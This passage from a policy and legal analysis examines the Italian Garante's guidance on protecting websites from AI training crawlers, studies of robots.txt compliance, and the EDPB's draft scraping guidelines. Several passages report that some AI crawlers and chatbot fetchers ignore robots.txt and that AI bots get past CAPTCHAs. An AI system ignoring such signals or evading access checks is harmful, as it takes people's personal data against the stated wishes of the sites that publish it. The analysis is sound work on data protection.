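Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. For bots in general, average compliance was 31 per cent with the partial ban and 26 per cent with the total ban. But for crawlers that collect AI training data, it rose from 35 per cent with the partial ban to 77 per cent with the total ban. The piano directory might therefore keep GPTBot away from its reviews more reliably by closing the whole site to it, though this evidence comes from a few weeks of traffic at a single site.

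Bots that fetch pages for chatbot users obey robots.txt less reliably, and their behaviour can change. When Liu and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to visit their sites in November 2024, its fetcher obeyed the file. Two years later, Chen and colleagues never saw it request the file, and OpenAI now states in its documentation that the rules "may not apply" to visits a user initiates. Liu and colleagues also tested 23 fetchers that outside companies run for apps inside ChatGPT, and 20 never requested the file.

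Many operators have not asked AI crawlers to stay away. On 7 October 2026 Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups' websites, and only 18 excluded any AI training crawler. Start-ups usually want attention, so they may often allow the crawlers deliberately. Among the 203 professional artists Liu and colleagues surveyed, ignorance is a likelier explanation, since 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt.

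### Data already collected

All four measures affect only future visits. When a site excludes ClaudeBot, for example, Anthropic takes this as a signal to leave the site's "future materials" out of its training datasets.

A lot of personal data may already be in circulation. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in the CommonPool dataset, and they estimate that it includes at least 136,000 images of people's CVs. Many sites began to exclude AI crawlers only in 2023, after Common Crawl had archived the pages that CommonPool uses.

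Even taking a site down may not remove its content from chatbots' answers. After leaving their 20 websites open for two months, Seiden and colleagues took ten offline and used robots.txt to ban all bots from the other ten. They questioned 18 chatbots one and two weeks later, and 12 still returned content from both groups of sites. The chatbots probably used copies that their developers or search engines had stored. Those copies may expire after more than two weeks, but a model already trained on the page would not change.

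Deleting the original does help with datasets like CommonPool, because they contain links to images that each user must download. The download software does not check a site's current robots.txt file, so a new rule there would have no effect, but it cannot fetch an image that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues could download only 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images in the smallest version of CommonPool. The captions, however, are part of the dataset itself. If the piano directory deleted a teacher's photograph today, later users could not download it from the directory but would still have the caption with the teacher's name.

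## Reactions to the guidance and later European rules

The first commentators on the information note mostly summarised it for practitioners. A week after the Garante's press release, the law firm DLA Piper, in *Innovation Law Insights* (2024), called the guidance "advisory and not mandatory" and a useful benchmark for controllers who want to protect the personal data they publish. The firm's only criticism was that AI bots can now easily get past CAPTCHAs. It recommended combining several defences, such as multi-factor authentication and analysis of how visitors move around a site, which would cost the piano directory far more than the robots.txt file it chose.

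The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen (2024) made the measures sound more like a duty. It called them "appropriate security measures", which is close to the wording of Article 32 GDPR, and advised controllers to consider them "among the various obligations imposed by the data protection law". The Garante had itself used Article 32's criteria, which encouraged this reading.

In August 2024 the Polish data protection authority, UODO, reported the guidance in *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2024), a bulletin item based on the Garante's press release. UODO repeated that the measures were not mandatory and added no opinion. None of the three disputed the Garante's decision to advise websites, although datenschutz notizen pointed out that the guidance was not about the companies that scrape them.

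### Who should do the work

That decision is open to criticism. The piano directory has not scraped anyone's data, yet it has to judge whether AI training is compatible with its purposes, edit a file and write down its reasons. Every other small operator in Italy has to do the same. The few companies that train large models have much more money and expertise than a firm with six employees, and if they filtered out personal data, they would protect people on every website at once. Under the Garante's approach, a child's protection depends partly on whether the operator of a particular page knows about GPTBot.

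In the Garante's defence, its decision left all the developers' own obligations in force, so an operator's failure to act does not make scraping lawful. Operators also know their pages better than the developers who scrape them. The directory's operator knows that parents name their children in reviews and can ask them to stop, though a council has less control over what it publishes.

The Garante also meant the guidance to be preliminary. UODO explained that the Garante was advising operators while several proceedings were pending, including one on whether OpenAI could rely on legitimate interests to scrape personal data. The guidance's preliminary status has become a weaker defence over time, because the Garante passed that question to Ireland and a court annulled its fine, leaving no Italian ruling on what developers must do.

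### What the Garante did next

On 27 November 2024 the Garante issued a warning to GEDI, then the publisher of the newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, about an agreement to supply its archives to OpenAI. The Garante's *Relazione annuale 2024* (2025), its annual report, describes the warning without naming either company. The Garante, which had learned of the agreement from the press, warned that the deal could breach the GDPR's rules on sensitive data, data about criminal convictions, informing people about the use of their data, and people's rights over that data, such as access and erasure.

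It did this under Article 58(2)(a) GDPR, which lets an authority warn a controller that planned processing is likely to break the law. A warning is milder than a ban or a fine, but unlike the note, it is a formal measure against a named controller.

Unlike a scraped website, GEDI had itself agreed to hand over the data. The distinction is legally sound but has an odd result. A publisher risks a formal warning if it licenses its archive to an AI developer but receives only voluntary advice if it leaves the same articles open to the developer's crawler, even though information about the people named in them may end up in the training data either way.

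The Garante describes the note in the same section of the annual report, but does not connect it with the GEDI warning or mention using it against any site operator. The section on AI in its *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) does not mention the note. Annual reports leave out many minor cases, so the Garante may have relied on the note in one of those, but it seems unlikely that it did so in any important case.

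The Garante and the Guardia di finanza, Italy's financial police, already check samples of websites remotely for compliance with the rules on cookies. The Garante cites 21 decisions from these checks in its report for 2024 and 15 in its report for 2025. Reading the same sites' robots.txt files would take very little extra work, but no rule requires operators to have one.

The authority has also continued to act against those who take data from public pages. In October 2025 it ruled that a company needed consent to send marketing emails to lawyers, even though their addresses came from their profession's public register.

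Much of the Garante's work on AI training in 2025 concerned companies that use their own users' data. It took part in two reviews led by the Irish authority. One concerned a plan to train AI on adults' public posts on two social networks, and the other concerned a similar plan by another network, starting on 3 November 2025. The Garante does not name the companies, but the details match Meta and LinkedIn. Both relied on legitimate interests, and people who wanted to stay out of the training data again had to object themselves. The Garante published information for Italians on how to do this.

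In another account of its work that year, the Garante (2026) highlighted "preventive activity" aimed at keeping scraped data out of AI training, but did not say what it had done. It may have taken further steps against scraping that the annual report does not describe.

### Guidance for those who scrape

Other authorities addressed their guidance to organisations that scrape. The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on 1 May 2024, nearly three weeks before the Garante adopted its note. DLA Piper calls the two documents similar, but the Dutch authority said that scrapers need an adequate legal basis for each category of personal data they collect. It also defined scraping more broadly, including, for example, a company's monitoring of online messages to manage its reputation.

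The most detailed guidance for scrapers is the EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026, adopted on 7 July 2026. They cover private organisations that scrape other people's websites, or hire a contractor to do so, to train or fine-tune generative AI. They also cover developers that reuse a dataset someone else has scraped. In that case, the scraper and the developer are normally each responsible for their own processing.

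The Garante declined to decide whether scraping for AI training is lawful, but the EDPB thinks a developer can sometimes rely on legitimate interests. In its example, a company trains a text model only on freely accessible pages where people have clearly made the content public themselves. The company also leaves out works whose rightsholders have objected to data mining, limits how much the model memorises, helps people exercise their rights, and publishes its sources. The EDPB thinks this company would generally pass the balancing test that legitimate interests require. The council's list of job candidates falls outside the example because the council put their names online.

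By contrast, a company cannot rely on legitimate interests if it collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and has no extra safeguards for the training data or against misuse.

The draft would also help operators find out who has used their pages. A developer that cannot inform everyone individually must at least publish the information, including its sources and the characteristics of its crawler. If a complete list of sources is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, it should list as many as it can and explain what is missing. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of web addresses with the dates of collection. The town council could then learn that a developer had trained on its page, even if the only bot in its server logs was Common Crawl's.

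The EDPB expects developers to filter out sensitive data before collection, delete any that get through, and test and monitor the model so that it does not reveal them. A developer that does all this may avoid breaching the general ban on processing sensitive data if it collected them only incidentally and its activity sufficiently resembles a search engine's. Together with the *Russmedia* ruling, this would put duties on both the marketplace that publishes sensitive data and the developer that scrapes them.

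### How robots.txt could gain legal weight

The Garante could only tell operators that robots.txt states a request. The EDPB would give developers legal reasons to respect it.

One reason is data minimisation. The EDPB writes that before collecting anything, a developer should exclude websites that "clearly oppose" scraping through technical measures. Its examples include robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and ai.txt, a newer file format meant for AI. The EDPB describes CAPTCHAs in much the same way as the Italian note but does not cite it.

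The other reason concerns the balancing test, which depends partly on what people can reasonably expect to happen to their data. In one of the EDPB's examples, an open platform does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping is possible, so they can reasonably expect AI developers to take the data they upload. In another, users cannot reasonably expect this because the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI training on their data.

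A developer that ignored such a platform's objection would find it harder to pass the balancing test. If it failed the test, it would probably have no legal basis for using the data, since the EDPB considers the other grounds in Article 6 less likely to apply. A data protection authority could then fine it or order it to stop using the data. The Garante's note could not have this effect because it addressed only operators.

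Under this approach, even a CAPTCHA that most bots can solve is worth using, because it shows that the operator does not want bots on its pages. The draft would mostly affect crawlers that ignore robots.txt, such as Bytespider.

However, the piano directory's robots.txt file might not be clear enough. It disallows the best-known AI crawlers by name and allows all others, so the developer of a lesser-known crawler could argue that the site does not clearly oppose scraping. The directory's terms of service do ban scraping, but the EDPB refers to opposition through technical measures when it discusses minimisation. The directory could exclude all crawlers, but it would lose its place in search results. A standard signal against AI training, like the one the IETF working group is trying to agree on, would solve this problem.

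The EDPB also reasons that users are less likely to expect scraping if they know that the site has measures against it, but few parents will ever open a robots.txt file. The directory should therefore say, in a sentence next to the review form, that it does not allow AI training. This would bring the directory closer to the EDPB's second platform.

A council would find it harder to object. If ANAC's opinion means that a council may not block AI crawlers from its transparency pages, the council cannot use robots.txt there to signal opposition. But the EDPB also states that the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent, so developers would still need a legal basis and have to consider that the candidates had not published their own names.

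Under the draft, logins keep some value even when a scraper could open an account. The EDPB lists leaving out pages behind a login among the safeguards that can help a developer pass the balancing test. It also suggests leaving out freely accessible data when people cannot be considered reasonably aware that the data are accessible, as may happen with online directories of names and contact details. Piano teachers who pay for their entries know that the entries are public, but the children in the reviews probably don't know that their data are accessible.

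The Garante took a stricter view of people's expectations in an April 2025 decision against an American company that runs a companion chatbot. According to the Garante's annual report for 2025, it reasoned that people who had never used the service had no direct relationship with the company and so could not reasonably expect it to process their data. The company has appealed. The EDPB treats the lack of a relationship as only one factor and says people may be aware that others can reuse what they put online.

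### Objections to the European draft

Wouter Seinen of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the draft gives more certainty to platforms that want to prevent AI training on their users' content. Campaigners want stricter guidance from the EDPB, but a company that sells scraping tools thinks the draft is already too strict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, responded to the consultation on 30 October 2026. It asked the EDPB to state more firmly when scraping for AI training is illegal, which in its view is "nearly always". It also objected that the draft does not cover data brokers who scrape the web and supply datasets to others without intending to train AI themselves. These brokers would have no guidance on steps such as limiting what they collect or establishing a legal basis before they start.

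EPIC is right that this is a serious gap. Common Crawl appears to fall within the exclusion. The GDPR still applies to organisations the draft leaves out and to developers that use their data. But the EDPB tells developers to respect a site's objection before collection, and here the data has already been collected. It does not say whether a developer must check the site's robots.txt file from when the archive was made, the current one, or both. Many sites have blocked AI crawlers in these files only since 2023, so the answer could decide whether a developer may use their older pages.

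Sally-Anne Hinfey makes the opposite case in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* (2026). She is the chief legal officer of Zyte, a scraping company with a commercial interest in the outcome. She objects that robots.txt is meant to manage automated traffic and cannot distinguish personal data from other data. Platforms write these files without giving their users a say, so a platform may exclude AI developers even when a user posted to reach the widest possible audience.

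Hinfey also argues that if the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent, its presence cannot be a prohibition. This does not follow. Only the person concerned can give consent, so a platform's silence cannot replace it. But reasonable expectations depend on circumstances, including a platform's public refusal to allow AI training, whoever decided on it. Hinfey accepts that a platform's signal could be one factor among several, which is how the EDPB treats it in the balancing test.

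The criticism is stronger against the EDPB's use of data minimisation. Whether a developer needs certain personal data does not depend on whether the website objects to scraping. A site may exclude crawlers to save bandwidth or to sell its content, and still contain the data a developer needs. The EDPB does not explain how a site's objection relates to data minimisation. Its wording also varies. In the body of the draft, developers "should" exclude such sites, but in the summary this is only one of the things they "could" do. The final version would be easier to defend if the EDPB relied on the balancing test alone.

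Hinfey's other main concern is competition. A dominant platform could edit a text file and gain what Hinfey calls a "de facto legal veto" over scraping by its rivals, while still training on the same posts itself or selling access to chosen partners. The plans the Garante reviewed in 2025 show that large social networks do want to train on their users' posts, and the EDPB's draft does not cover a company's use of its own data. A platform's objection would therefore protect its users from other companies but not from the platform itself. Hinfey would prefer the EDPB to focus on how scrapers protect people, such as by anonymising data. That would help only if scrapers anonymised the data properly, which website operators could not check.

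The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. On 17 November the EDPB's consultation page still listed only the July draft, and no final version appears to have followed. Brian Hengesbaugh of the law firm Baker McKenzie, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2026), expects small but possibly important clarifications and no major change of structure. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) covers how data protection law fits with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It took just over a year to go from draft to final version. At the same pace, the scraping guidelines would be ready in the summer of 2027.
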